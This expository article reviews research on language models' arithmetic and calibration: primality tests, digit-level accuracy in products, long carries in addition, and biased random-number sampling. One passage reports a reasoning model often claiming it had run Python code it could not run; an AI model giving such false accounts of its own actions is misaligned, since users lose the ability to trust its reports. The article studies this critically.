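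In March, GPT-4's written working contained little actual calculation. For 19997, it listed the primes it needed to try as divisors and then stated that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions. In June it usually skipped the working, and its average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4.

Chen and colleagues later revised their paper and added 500 random composites from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% on the primes alone to 51.1% on the mixed test, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If the models' answers on the primes were the same in both versions, subtraction gives each model's accuracy on the composites. We can then estimate how the models would do on numbers drawn at random from this range, of which only 11% are prime.

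| Answers from | 500 primes | 500 random composites | Both together | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 11% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 89% |
| "Prime" unless the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | 67% | 84% | 71% |
| GPT-4, March | 98% | 70% | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-4, June | 2% | 100% | 51% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7% | 92% | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 87% | 66% | 76% | 68% |

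On random numbers the ranking reverses, and the June version of GPT-4 scores 16 points higher than the March version. The higher score doesn't appear to reflect any knowledge of primes, because answering "composite" is usually right for random numbers.

The March version of GPT-4 did almost exactly as well as a rule that looks only at the last digit. This may be a coincidence, since the totals don't show which composites the model identified correctly. But the rule would also explain the result on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites. Those were all products of two primes above 30, so none of them can be recognized as composite from the last digit.

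Their verdict that all four models were "equally awful" is a little harsh. About 70% of the numbers in this range with no factor below 30 are prime, so a reasoner who had checked for factors up to 30 and then run out of time should have answered "prime" to every one of their composites, and would have been wrong each time. Their test shows that the models did not finish the calculation, but not whether they answered "prime" by lazy default or as a sensible guess.

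A reasoner who has checked only the last digit should answer "composite", because only 28% of the numbers that pass that check are prime. "Prime" becomes the better guess only after ruling out 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 as factors, when the share reaches 53%. If the March version checked little more than the last digit, "prime" was the wrong default for random numbers.

### Invented factorisations

The 500 primes came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). Zhang, Press and colleagues used only primes because they wanted to see how a model justifies a wrong answer, and a model that calls a prime composite has to produce a false factorisation, which is easy to check.

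When not asked to work step by step, GPT-4 got 374 of the 500 primes wrong and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 339 wrong. Across this and two other sets of questions, the first token was "Yes" or "No" at least 95% of the time, so the models gave their answer before any working, and the explanation that followed had to fit it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,791 was not prime because it was 13 × 751, which is actually 9,763.

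Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model in a new chat whether each supposed factor divided the number. GPT-4 rejected its false factors in 346 of the 374 cases, and ChatGPT did so in 125 of 339. The researchers call the error a snowballed hallucination because, after making one mistake, the model makes further claims that it would reject in isolation.

GPT-4's 93% may overstate its ability to recognize false factors. The numbers were all prime, so "No" was the correct answer to every question about a factor. Only one number in 13 is a multiple of 13, for example, so a model could score well by guessing "No" without doing any division. Such guessing can't explain ChatGPT's result, since it accepted most of its own false factors.

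The wrong answer and the false explanation should also be judged separately. Someone without time to look for factors is right to guess, with 89% credence, that a number near 10,000 is composite, but that doesn't support any particular factorisation. Checking the last digits is enough to reject 13 × 751, which must end in 3. The same check refutes the paper's other two examples, 13 × 745 for 9677 and 3 × 3577 for 10733.

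Repeated sampling gives a rough idea of the probabilities behind these answers. At a temperature of 1, the share of samples that give an answer estimates the model's probability for it. Zhang and colleagues could not see the models' token probabilities, but they reran the questions at a temperature of 0.9, which is close to 1. GPT-4 was wrong on 377 primes and ChatGPT on 312, so on average they gave "prime" a probability of about 25% and 38%, respectively. Both figures lie between the 11% chance that a random number in this range is prime and the 48% chance for a number not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

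GPT-4's probabilities for individual numbers were probably unreasonable, although the averages look reasonable. If it had given every prime a 25% chance of being prime, it would have got all 500 wrong at temperature zero, where it always picks the more likely answer. It got 126 right, so it must have favoured "prime" for some numbers and "composite" for others. The numbers had no small factors that could explain this, and their size would have helped little, because the density of primes falls only from 14% to 10% between 1,000 and 20,000. The model may have memorised some of the primes from lists or responded to something irrelevant in the digits.

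### What step-by-step working changed

When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", GPT-4's errors fell from 374 to 37 and ChatGPT's from 339 to 2. The instruction may have improved the models' reasoning, or it may only have switched their default answer from "No" to "Yes". We can't tell which from this test, because every number in it was prime. Written reasoning should help in principle, since testing a number below 20,000 takes at most 34 short divisions. But a model could also get full marks here by listing the possible divisors and simply asserting that none of them works. Narayanan and Kapoor found GPT-4 doing this a few months later.

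Measured accuracy also depends on how replies are scored. Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT got 99.6% of these primes right when it worked step by step, but Chen and colleagues report 7.4% for the March version of the same model. Although the prompts were not identical, much of the gap probably comes from how each team marked the replies. The March version tended to write "No" first and then reason step by step before concluding that the number was prime. Such a reply contains two answers, and the model does more computation before giving the second. Chen and colleagues counted the opening "No", while Zhang and colleagues read the step-by-step replies by hand.

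Later benchmarks kept the all-prime list. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) gave it to 14 models and asked them to answer yes or no first, then give a factorisation if the answer was no, so they could not show any working before answering. It grouped the list with 1,000 questions about senators and flights for which the right answer is always "No", so a model that always said "No" would be right on two thirds of the group. *SAC3* (2023) and *SCE* (2025), which propose ways to detect false answers, pair the same kind of prime questions with a prewritten false reply that the number is not prime, so a detector could get a perfect score on those questions by flagging every "No".

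### The digits of 10463

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, looked for the parts of a prompt that set off a particular false statement. They measure the association between some input tokens s and some output tokens o as

Ψ = log [ P(output contains o | input contains s) / P(output contains o) ].

The tokens in s need not be adjacent. To estimate Ψ, the researchers made 512 variants of each prompt by randomly replacing tokens with similar ones, and counted how often the model repeated the false statement. They then built the strongest trigger one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each step.

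One of their examples is the prime 10463. Asked whether it is prime, the model replied "No" and gave the factorisation 103 × 101, which equals 10,403. The search identified the tokens "104", "63" and "prime" as the trigger. The researchers then wrote new prompts around these tokens. One described a trial in which 10463 was the "prime defendant", and the model again replied that 10463 = 103 × 101. In another, random filler ran into the digits to make 10310463. This prompt contained no question and did not include the word "prime", but the model answered 103 × 100101, which equals 10,310,403.

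This is direct evidence of a surface cue. The product of 103 and 101 is 10403, which differs from 10463 in one digit, and the model offered these factors whether or not it had been asked about primes. A plausible explanation is that it recalled a similar-looking product. However, the instruction to answer yes or no and then give a factorisation stayed in place throughout, so the experiment explains why the model chose 103 and 101 better than why it answered "No".

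On prime questions in general, keeping the trigger and replacing the other half of the prompt reproduced the false statement 70% of the time for Llama-70B and 29% for the much smaller Olmo-7B. The best competing method for finding triggers reached 39% and 25%. Sun and colleagues selected the 100 prompts in each subject whose false statements recurred most often, so these rates are not typical. They could also search Olmo's training text, because it is public. Across all their subjects, the triggers that worked most reliably on Olmo tended to appear alongside the false statement in the training documents (correlation 0.72).

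### Mersenne primes and lookalikes

Famous numbers provide another kind of cue. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, gave five models a list of 25 numbers with up to 54 digits, three times each, around New Year 2025. The models could show their working. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did best. The other four, including the smaller o1-mini, did clearly worse than o1 and about as well as each other.

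The most common errors were on large primes. However, the models recognised Mersenne primes, which have the form 2^p − 1, whatever their size, but often also called composites of that form prime. Rahman and Mishra call these composites "lookalikes" and take the errors as a sign of pattern-matching.

Some of these errors are reasonable guesses. The list included 2^p − 1 for all nine prime exponents from 7 to 37, and five of the nine numbers are prime. Given only that the exponent is a prime in this range, the right probability that the number is prime is 56%. "Prime" is therefore the best guess for 2^29 − 1, although that number is composite. The same reasoning does not justify answering "prime" for 2^27 − 1, because 27 is composite and 2^n − 1 is always composite when n is.

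Showing that the other four lookalikes are not prime takes only a little more work. Fermat's rule leaves few primes that could divide 2^p − 1, and in each case the first or second candidate is a factor. For 2^11 − 1, or 2,047, the first candidate is 23, and 2,047 is 23 × 89. Models that can write out long calculations should have found these factors, so their errors suggest that they answered based on the form of the numbers without checking for factors.

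Rahman and Mishra later tested newer models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on a different number puzzle. The newest model in any of these primality tests is therefore o1, from December 2024, and the results may not hold for the models of 2026.

### Whether people mostly ask about primes

The fact that someone chose to ask about 10463 can justify a credence above 11% that it is prime, as with the examiner who picks primes half the time. The tests above suggest that people often ask about primes. Zhang and colleagues used only primes, and Rahman and Mishra's list includes well-known ones such as 514,229, which is in the Fibonacci sequence, and the 36-digit 32! − 1.

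Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a similar origin for the models' defaults. One version of a model may have seen more questions about primes during its later training, and another more questions about composites. Each default would then reflect the base rate of primes in training questions that have little to do with the number the model is asked about.

This defence of high credences has limits. It cannot justify a high credence that a number is prime when the last digit rules it out. Nor can it justify near-certainty about a number that the model has not checked, unless almost every number people ask about is prime. It also makes a prediction about size. Suppose people are k times as likely to ask about a prime as about a composite of similar size. Then, taking the density of primes as 1/ln N,

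odds that N is prime, given that someone asked = k / (ln N − 1).

If k is 8.2, the credence that a number is prime is 50% for numbers near 10,000 but only 24% for numbers near a trillion. The credence stays the same only if people favour primes more strongly among larger numbers, as the examiner does.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared a language model's probability that a number is prime with 1/ln N, or with the number's small factors. The studies above score answers rather than probabilities, use numbers that are far from random, or both.

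The test would be simple to run on any model whose token probabilities are available. A tester would draw random numbers of several sizes, ask whether each is prime, and record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the immediate answer. Near 10,000, the probability of "yes" should rise from 11% to 22%, 33%, 41% and 47% as the model rules out divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn. Sorting the composites by their smallest factor would show which of these factors the model detects. If it detects multiples of 3 but not of 7, the probability of "yes" should be close to zero for composites whose smallest factor is 3, and no lower for those whose smallest factor is 7 than for primes.

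The tester should also state in the prompt how the numbers were drawn. If the model still gives high probabilities after being told that the numbers are random, it can't be relying on people's tendency to ask about primes. Models that reason in writing would need to be tested on much larger numbers, because they can finish the divisions for a five-digit number. A Miller–Rabin test of a 40-digit number takes more than a hundred multiplications of numbers that long, so a model without a calculator could well remain uncertain.

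## Which digits of a product language models get right

A question about a prime gives a tester one probability to compare with the right one, while a multiplication gives one for each digit of the answer. Some digits take much more work than others. In 592 × 392 = 232,064, the last digit can be found from 2 × 2 alone, but the middle digits need most of the calculation. Someone who answers in a hurry should therefore be sure of some digits and close to guessing on others.

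### What a little work settles

A reasoner who has not looked at two numbers can still use base rates to predict the digits of their product. Products of random three-digit numbers begin with a 2 about 18% of the time and with a 9 only 3% of the time. They end in a 0 in 27% of cases and in a 4 in 12%. The digits in between are spread almost evenly, so each value should be given a probability of about 10%.

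The table shows a reasoner's credence in each correct digit after one short calculation, if it treats everything it has not used as random. A dash means the calculation leaves the credence roughly unchanged.

| Step | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 18% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 2 × 2 = 4 | – | – | – | – | 20% | 100% |
| 92 × 92 = 8,464 | – | – | – | 20% | 100% | 100% |
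| 600 × 400 = 240,000 | 98% | 17% | – | – | – | – |

When both numbers end in 2, their product ends in 4 and its tens digit must be even, which halves the options for that digit. Rounding the numbers first almost always gives the correct first digit, 2. Numbers that round to 600 and 400 have products between 192,500 and 292,500, and only 1.6% of the pairs give a product below 200,000.

A finer estimate also gives the second digit. The product lies between 590 × 390 = 230,100 and 600 × 400 = 240,000, so it begins with 23. Its last two digits are those of 92 × 92, which leaves only the thousands and hundreds digits, and these take more work. Schoolbook multiplication uses nine small products, one for each pair of digits. The hundreds digit depends on six of them and the thousands digit on eight, plus the carries from the right. A reasoner who stops before working out these two digits should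 be certain of the other four, but should give 232,064 a probability of only about 2%.

Both numbers in this product are 8 less than a multiple of 100, so the answer is 240,000 − 8 × 1,000 + 64. Anyone who notices this shortcut can be certain of every digit, but most products don't have one.

### Sure of the first digit, unsure of the last

Language models normally write a number from left to right, so they have to produce the first digit before any of the others. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested how confident three small models from 2023 were in the first and last digits of 592 × 392. The models were Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. Each prompt included two correct multiplications, and the model then answered directly. To measure confidence, the researchers ran each model repeatedly,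 switching off a random part of the network each time, and measured how much its output varied.

Both Llama models gave the correct first digit, 2, with high confidence. They produced the correct sixth digit, 4, in only about 20% of runs. When the models were given the first five digits, 23206, the smaller model's confidence in the 4 doubled and the larger model's more than tripled.

The pattern held across other products. These are the average confidences in the correct digit, over ten problems of each size:

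| Model | Digits in each number | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the earlier ones supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 3 | 78% | 22% | 45% |
| Llama 2-7B | 5 | 87% | 11% | 25% |
| Llama 2-13B | 3 | 72% | 40% | 68% |
| Llama 2-13B | 5 | 86% | 13% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 99% | 22% | 55% |

The first-digit results are roughly what we would expect if the models did only a little computation. Gambardella and colleagues think it likely that the models round internally to something like 600 × 400, though they did not look inside the models to check. Rounding cannot always give the right first digit, because adding one to each input can turn a leading 9 into a leading 1. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856 and 317 × 317 is 100,489.

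The last digit is the easiest to calculate, but the models' probabilities for it were the furthest from the correct 100%. A model that used only the frequency of each last digit would give the correct one 14.5% on average. On five-digit numbers, the two Llama models gave it 11% and 13%, so they showed no sign of having multiplied the last digits. This may be partly because they got the length of the answer wrong. For 592 × 392, the Llama models' most common output in the sixth position was the marker that ends the answer, so they often stopped a digit early.

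It is also odd that the earlier digits helped, because 2 × 2 is enough to give the last digit. Someone who hadn't worked that out could still find the last digit from the other five by using remainders. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The remainders of 592 and 392 are 7 and 5, and 7 × 5 = 35 leaves 8, so the product must also leave 8. Its first five digits, 2, 3, 2, 0 and 6, add up to 13, so the last digit must be 4. It seems unlikely that the models did this, since it takes far more work than 2 × 2.

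Gambardella and colleagues point out that the last digit of a product does not depend on the others, so errors in it need more explanation than the common one for late errors, that mistakes accumulate as a model builds on its own wrong digits. They suggest that a model's internal state reflects that the digits so far are wrong, and that the model then continues with more wrong digits. A correct beginning may also make it clearer that one digit is still missing.

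### Accuracy at the ends and in the middle

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues described models getting some digits of a product right even when the whole answer was wrong. *Large Language Models* (2026) contains two typical cases. A model gave 299 × 89 as 26,911 when the answer is 26,611, and 378 × 64 as 24,072 when the answer is 24,192. In both cases the first two digits and the last digit are correct. The paper prints only the end of the model's output, so the model may have written out some working first.

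Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, measured accuracy at each digit position. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 6,480 to 64,800 products of three- to five-digit numbers. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time. Accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, and the drop was largest for the longest numbers.

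They explain this by the number of input digits needed to determine each output digit. They keep some of the input digits, replace the rest with zeros, and measure how often the new product still has the right digit in a given position. The last digit of each input is always enough to determine the last output digit. For example, 002 × 002 and 592 × 392 both end in 4. No small selection of input digits works well for the middle output digits.

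The first digit falls between these cases. Keeping only the leading digits of 592 and 392 gives 500 × 300 = 150,000, which starts with the wrong digit. Someone who saw only the 5 and the 3 should favour a leading 1 over a leading 2, with a credence of about 65% in the 1. Keeping two digits of each number gives 590 × 390 = 230,100, which starts with the correct digit, 2.

Deng and colleagues conclude that models collect shortcuts, starting with those that need the fewest digits, and never learn the method of multiplication. The U-shape is weak evidence that they never learn the method, because any learner that picks up easy patterns before hard ones would pass through the same stage, even one that ends up with the full method. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely under standard training and then reached 99% accuracy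 after researchers made a single addition to it. It had learned to store partial products and retrieve them when needed. According to the article, the main obstacle is the distance between pieces of information that belong together.

A few thousand products were enough to teach similar models the last digit, so the Llama 2 models probably failed because they lacked practice rather than the capacity to learn it. The format may have helped too, because Deng and colleagues put a space between digits so that each was a separate token.

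A model that has done only the easy parts of a multiplication can get just 10% of the middle digits right and still be well calibrated there, provided it gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Deng and colleagues report only accuracy, not probabilities, so their results don't show whether the models did this.

In a test that apparently used products of two-digit numbers, models got 73% right when they answered directly, 86% when they had learned to write out standard long multiplication, and 98% with the Egyptian method, which replaces multiplication with repeated doubling. The Egyptian method took the most steps, but each step was easy to predict.

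### Confidence on long carries

Addition shows more clearly how a digit can depend on a distant one. The sum 2,451 + 3,549 is 6,000, but 2,450 + 3,549 is 5,999. The last column changes the first digit of the sum because the two columns in between each add up to 9, so they pass on any carry.

Someone who looks only at the first column, 2 + 3, knows that the answer starts with 5 or 6. The next column usually decides which. If it adds up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if it adds up to 10 or more, there is one. In random sums it adds up to 9 one time in ten, and then the reasoner has to look further right. After seeing w such columns in a row, which happens with probability 10^(−w), the reasoner should still give each of the two digits a probability of about 50%.

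Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested this on masked diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in any order. Such a model starts with every position blank. It usually fills in the position where it is most confident, then recalculates its confidence for the rest. Kim and No compared this rule with the schoolbook order, which starts from the units digit, using numbers of 32 digits each.

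A small model trained on 20,000 random sums solved every ordinary test sum, whether it started from the units or went in order of confidence. On sums with at least 28 consecutive columns adding up to 9, it still got everything right when it started from the units, but got 0.8% wrong when it went in order of confidence. A second model, whose training followed the confidence order, got 9.2% of these sums wrong when it used that order and none wrong when it started from the units.

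The mistakes came in the column just left of the row of nines, where the digit depends on a carry from the far end. The models acted as if this column received a carry whenever it produced one, but producing a carry has no effect on whether it receives one. In 751 cases, the second model filled in this column before any of the columns the carry had to cross. It followed the false rule every time and was right in 441 cases, or 59%. The model was more confident about this column than about any other blank at that moment, although the units digit was still blank and needed only a one-digit addition.

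The same thing happened with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model trained on ordinary text. On 200 sums with 28 such columns, it solved 183 when it filled in digits in order of confidence and all 200 when it started from the units. It gave the wrong digits next to the row of nines an average probability of 96%. That average doesn't measure the model's overall overconfidence, because it covers only mistakes and even a calibrated reasoner is sometimes wrong at 96%. But the model filled in those digits while about half of the row was still blank, so it had no good reason to be so sure.

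High confidence of this kind can come from good calibration on ordinary sums. A rule that uses the three columns to the right fails to determine the carry in only one random sum in a thousand, so a model that follows it can be nearly certain on average and nearly always right. But the nines are visible in the question, and a good bounded reasoner would notice them, treat such sums as a separate class and lower its credence to 50% until it had followed the carry. Kim and No's models had learned how often the shortcut works, but had not learned to check whether the digits it uses determine the carry.

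An ordinary language model writes a number from the leading digit unless it is trained or prompted to write it backwards. Writing a sum backwards would mean that each digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the column before. Working backwards should help less with products, because the hundreds digit of 232,064, for example, still takes three new digit products.

Problems that only look as if they will produce a long carry can be harder than problems that do produce one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three training checkpoints on problems sorted by their carries. Accuracy was between 96.8% and 100% when a carry ran through every digit, and lowest, between 65.6% and 73.8%, when the digits misleadingly suggested a long carry. The models may have used the appearance of a long carry as a surface cue instead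 of following the carry itself. The results combine direct answers with answers after written reasoning, so they do not show which kind the misleading problems affected more.

### Carries in larger models

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several leading models of 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers and "Write just the answer". They used 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models were already making mistakes at 20 digits, and only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code stayed close to 100% accuracy at every length. The instruction limits only the reply, and a reasoning model may work through the sum first, so not all of these are direct answers.

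Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In the first, the model shifted one of the numbers by a few places before adding. In the second, it carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from a column that added up to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were of the second kind.

A reasoner who only estimates each column should be least certain about the carry when the total is 9 or 10, so it makes sense that the mistakes occur there. They also look independent. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 67% for p = 2% and n = 20. A calibrated model would therefore become less sure of the whole answer as the number of borderline columns grew, but Bie and colleagues scored the answers without measuring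 confidence.

### Direct answers from current models

At least one model can now usually do multiplications of the kind that Llama 2 got wrong. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked leading models to multiply two four-digit numbers, each one digit longer than 592 and 392, and answer directly. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right after seeing ten solved examples. An answer counts only if every digit is right, so the model must have got each digit, including the last, right at least that often.

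Written reasoning still greatly improves accuracy on harder problems. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) checked the first 15 significant digits of each product. GPT-5 got 14.2% of the products right at its lowest reasoning setting and 97.8% at its highest. DeepSeek v3.1 got 20.2% right without reasoning and 63.6% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 20.6% at its lowest setting and 42.2% at its highest.

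Models have also improved at longer chains of small calculations. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) generated expressions such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. Each expression had five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99, and the models had to give the result immediately. He then repeated the problem in the prompt, which gives a model more text to process before it answers but no new information.

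| Model | Problem shown once | Problem shown ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

The newer models apparently use the repeated text to do more of the calculation. Irrelevant text had a less consistent effect. Counting from 1 to 100 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's to 31.8%. Baherwani and colleagues caution that extra tokens also change the positions of the other tokens and how the model attends to them, so more computation may not explain the whole gain.

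All these tests score complete answers, and none reports the probability that a current model gives to each digit. Anyone who measures those probabilities will need to keep the prompt fixed. If repeating 592 × 392 ten times in the prompt lets a model do more of the calculation, the probabilities it should give to the middle digits also change, even though the question is the same.

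## Distant digits, hashes and random draws

The middle digits of 592 × 392 look random only to someone who has not finished the multiplication. A distant digit of pi takes far more work, so nobody can compute it in a quick answer. No partial calculation makes any value more likely than another, so each digit from 0 to 9 should still get a probability of 10%.

Hashes pose the same problem. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string by a rule that scrambles it thoroughly. For example, the widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Someone who has not run the function should give each of the 16 possible characters a probability of 6.25%, for a log loss of 4 bits per character. As with pi, this assumes that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved.

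A tester can hash a sentence that is not in a model's training text and get the correct answer at once, but nobody can look up the 10^100th digit of pi. A few hashes are famous, as are the early digits of pi. The SHA-256 hash of an empty text appears on many web pages, so a model may be right to give a high probability to e3b0 as its first four characters.

### Predicting digits that look random

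No published study appears to have measured the probabilities that a large language model gives to digits of pi it cannot have memorised, and no well-known study has done this for hashes. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer on pi, but nearly all the digits they tested it on were in its training data.

The closest evidence comes from *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), which measured how well a model predicted each symbol in long binary sequences from the symbols before it. On the binary digits of pi, its log loss stayed at one bit per digit, the score for always giving 50% to 0 and 50% to 1. This is a test of credences because each predicted digit is already fixed, and the model gave the right credences.

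The same model did find patterns in other sequences. Its loss on the Rudin–Shapiro sequence fell to 0.04 bits per term after a million terms. Each term in that sequence is a simple function of the binary digits of its position, but the correlations between terms vanish at every distance.

Another sequence had a 1 for each prime and a 0 for every other number. Near one million, a predictor that uses only the density of primes, 1/ln n, has an average loss of 0.37 bits per number. Ruling out even numbers would lower the loss to 0.30, and ruling out multiples of 3 as well would lower it to 0.25. The model's loss was 0.28, slightly better than with only even numbers ruled out. However, the model was continuing a row of zeros and ones, which is different from judging whether a written number such as 10463 is prime.

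Hashes would allow a similar test of a large language model. The tester would hash several hundred random sentences, ask for the first character of each hash, and read the model's probabilities for the 16 possible characters. An average loss well above 4 bits would show that the model favors some characters without grounds. The model would have to answer directly, because a model that reasons at length might be able to work through SHA-256's 64 rounds of arithmetic on 32-bit numbers.

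### A credence and a sample

Many more studies have asked language models to pick random numbers, a task people often confuse with the one above. The question "What is the 10^100th digit of pi?" has one correct answer, and a reasoner can assign a probability to each possible digit. "Pick a random digit" is a request for a sample, so no single digit is a wrong reply, and only many repetitions can show whether each digit comes up equally often.

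A person might answer "7" to both questions every time and still know that the digit of pi is just as likely to be any other value, since 7 is then as good a guess as any. Likewise, a model that always picks 42 is not stating a belief by doing so.

Guessing a distant digit of pi and drawing a random digit are harder to separate in a language model, because next-token probabilities produce both answers. A tester who estimates a model's credences by sampling it repeatedly and counting the answers would mistake a tendency to reply "7" for near certainty that the digit is 7. Studies of random draws show that models have such tendencies, but not whether they also affect answers about pi.

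Pretrained models predict what people write, and people do not pick digits evenly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. A model that gave 7 a probability of 28% after such a request would be a poor source of random digits but could be a well-calibrated predictor of human replies.

### Favourite numbers

*Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) tested models on sequences of 100 random draws, in which the model could see its earlier draws. Models were good at identifying the distribution a prompt described but poor at sampling from it.

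In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked for a single number in each call. He tested six models in seven languages, with three ranges and six temperatures, and made 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in all. The most common answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100. The prompt's language also affected the choice.

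One of the models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning. In about 10% of cases the reasoning included the idea of using digits of pi, but the model always dropped it because it could not recall enough digits and would still have to choose a position at random. In more than 60% of cases the model proposed running a Python function, and it often wrote that it had done so, although it could not run code.

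One of the model's replies described a method in which seven coin flips give a number N from 0 to 127. If N is at most 99, the result is N + 1, and otherwise it is N − 28. The reply included the false claim that each outcome leads to a different result. N = 71 and N = 100 both give 72, for example, and every number from 72 to 99 is twice as likely as the others.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) also tested single draws by asking GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, for a uniform random whole number from 1 to 100. They repeated the test on five other models.

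| Model | Most common number | Share of draws | Different numbers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 77.5% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

In 200 draws from 100 possible numbers, a fair generator would pick each number twice on average and produce about 87 different numbers. GPT-5.4 came closest, but it picked 73 about 22 times.

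GPT-4o also chose 7 in 97% of draws from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it avoided 42 but picked 37 in 52% of draws. When they ruled out 7, it picked 3 in 71%. Excluding the most frequent number therefore shifted the bias to another number.

### The cost of using draws as credences

Suppose someone used GPT-4o's draws as credences about a number that really is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, such as two distant digits of pi, with 00 counting as 100. They would give 42 a probability of 78%. If they spread the rest evenly, each of the other 99 numbers would get 0.22%, and the average log loss would be

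0.01 × 0.36 + 0.99 × 8.81 = 8.73 bits,

compared with 6.64 bits for giving every number 1%. An even spread of the remaining 22% is the most favourable assumption, so the true cost would be higher. For a single digit, 97% on one value and an even spread over the other nine gives a loss of at least 7.41 bits, compared with 3.32 for admitting ignorance.

These would be very bad credences, but Jang and colleagues also found evidence that a model's draws can differ from the probabilities it states. When they told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

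The total variation distance between a distribution and its target is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. Over five targets, the average distance was 52% for GPT-4o's draws and 3% for the probabilities it stated.

A model can easily state probabilities that are in its prompt, so a second test, on 100 survey questions, is more informative. The model had to estimate how Americans had answered each question. Its direct estimates differed from the real results by 22% on average. When it played 100 individual respondents instead, the pooled answers differed by 46%. A test on hashes or digits of pi should therefore collect both stated probabilities and repeated answers, since the two could differ just as much.

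The next-token probabilities were as lopsided as the draws. GPT-4o's odds in favour of A were about 2.5 million to 1 with the 70/30 instruction and 665 to 1 without any instruction. The instruction apparently acted as a hint about which letter was correct. Flattening the probabilities to 70% and 30% would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

Written reasoning did not help much either. Jang and colleagues told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The method is sound, but the model's "random" numbers for this task all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

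### Many draws in one reply

Models are better at drawing random numbers when they make all the draws in one reply. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions. Each model gave 1,000 numbers in a single reply, and then one number in each of 1,000 separate calls. A model passed if a statistical test did not reject its numbers at the 1% level, so a true random generator would pass about 99% of the time.

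When the models gave their draws in a single reply, the median model passed the test for one distribution in 15 (7%), and the best passed 40%. When the draws came from separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none. Both tests are strict, because 1,000 draws can reveal fairly small biases, but the models tested included some from 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

When a model gives several numbers in a single reply, it can choose later ones to balance those it has already given. This makes the overall frequencies more even without making the draws random. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for sequences of ten whole numbers from 0 to 10. Truly random sequences most often contain three repeats, and so did those from the pretrained models. For every instruction-tuned model, the most common number of repeats was zero,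 which occurs in only about one in 650 random sequences.

Jang and colleagues found further evidence that such lists are not random. When they asked GPT-4o ten times for a list of 20 draws, the items came in almost the same order each time. Such a list is more like a description of the distribution than a set of samples, which may be why its frequencies match the distribution so much better than those of separate draws.

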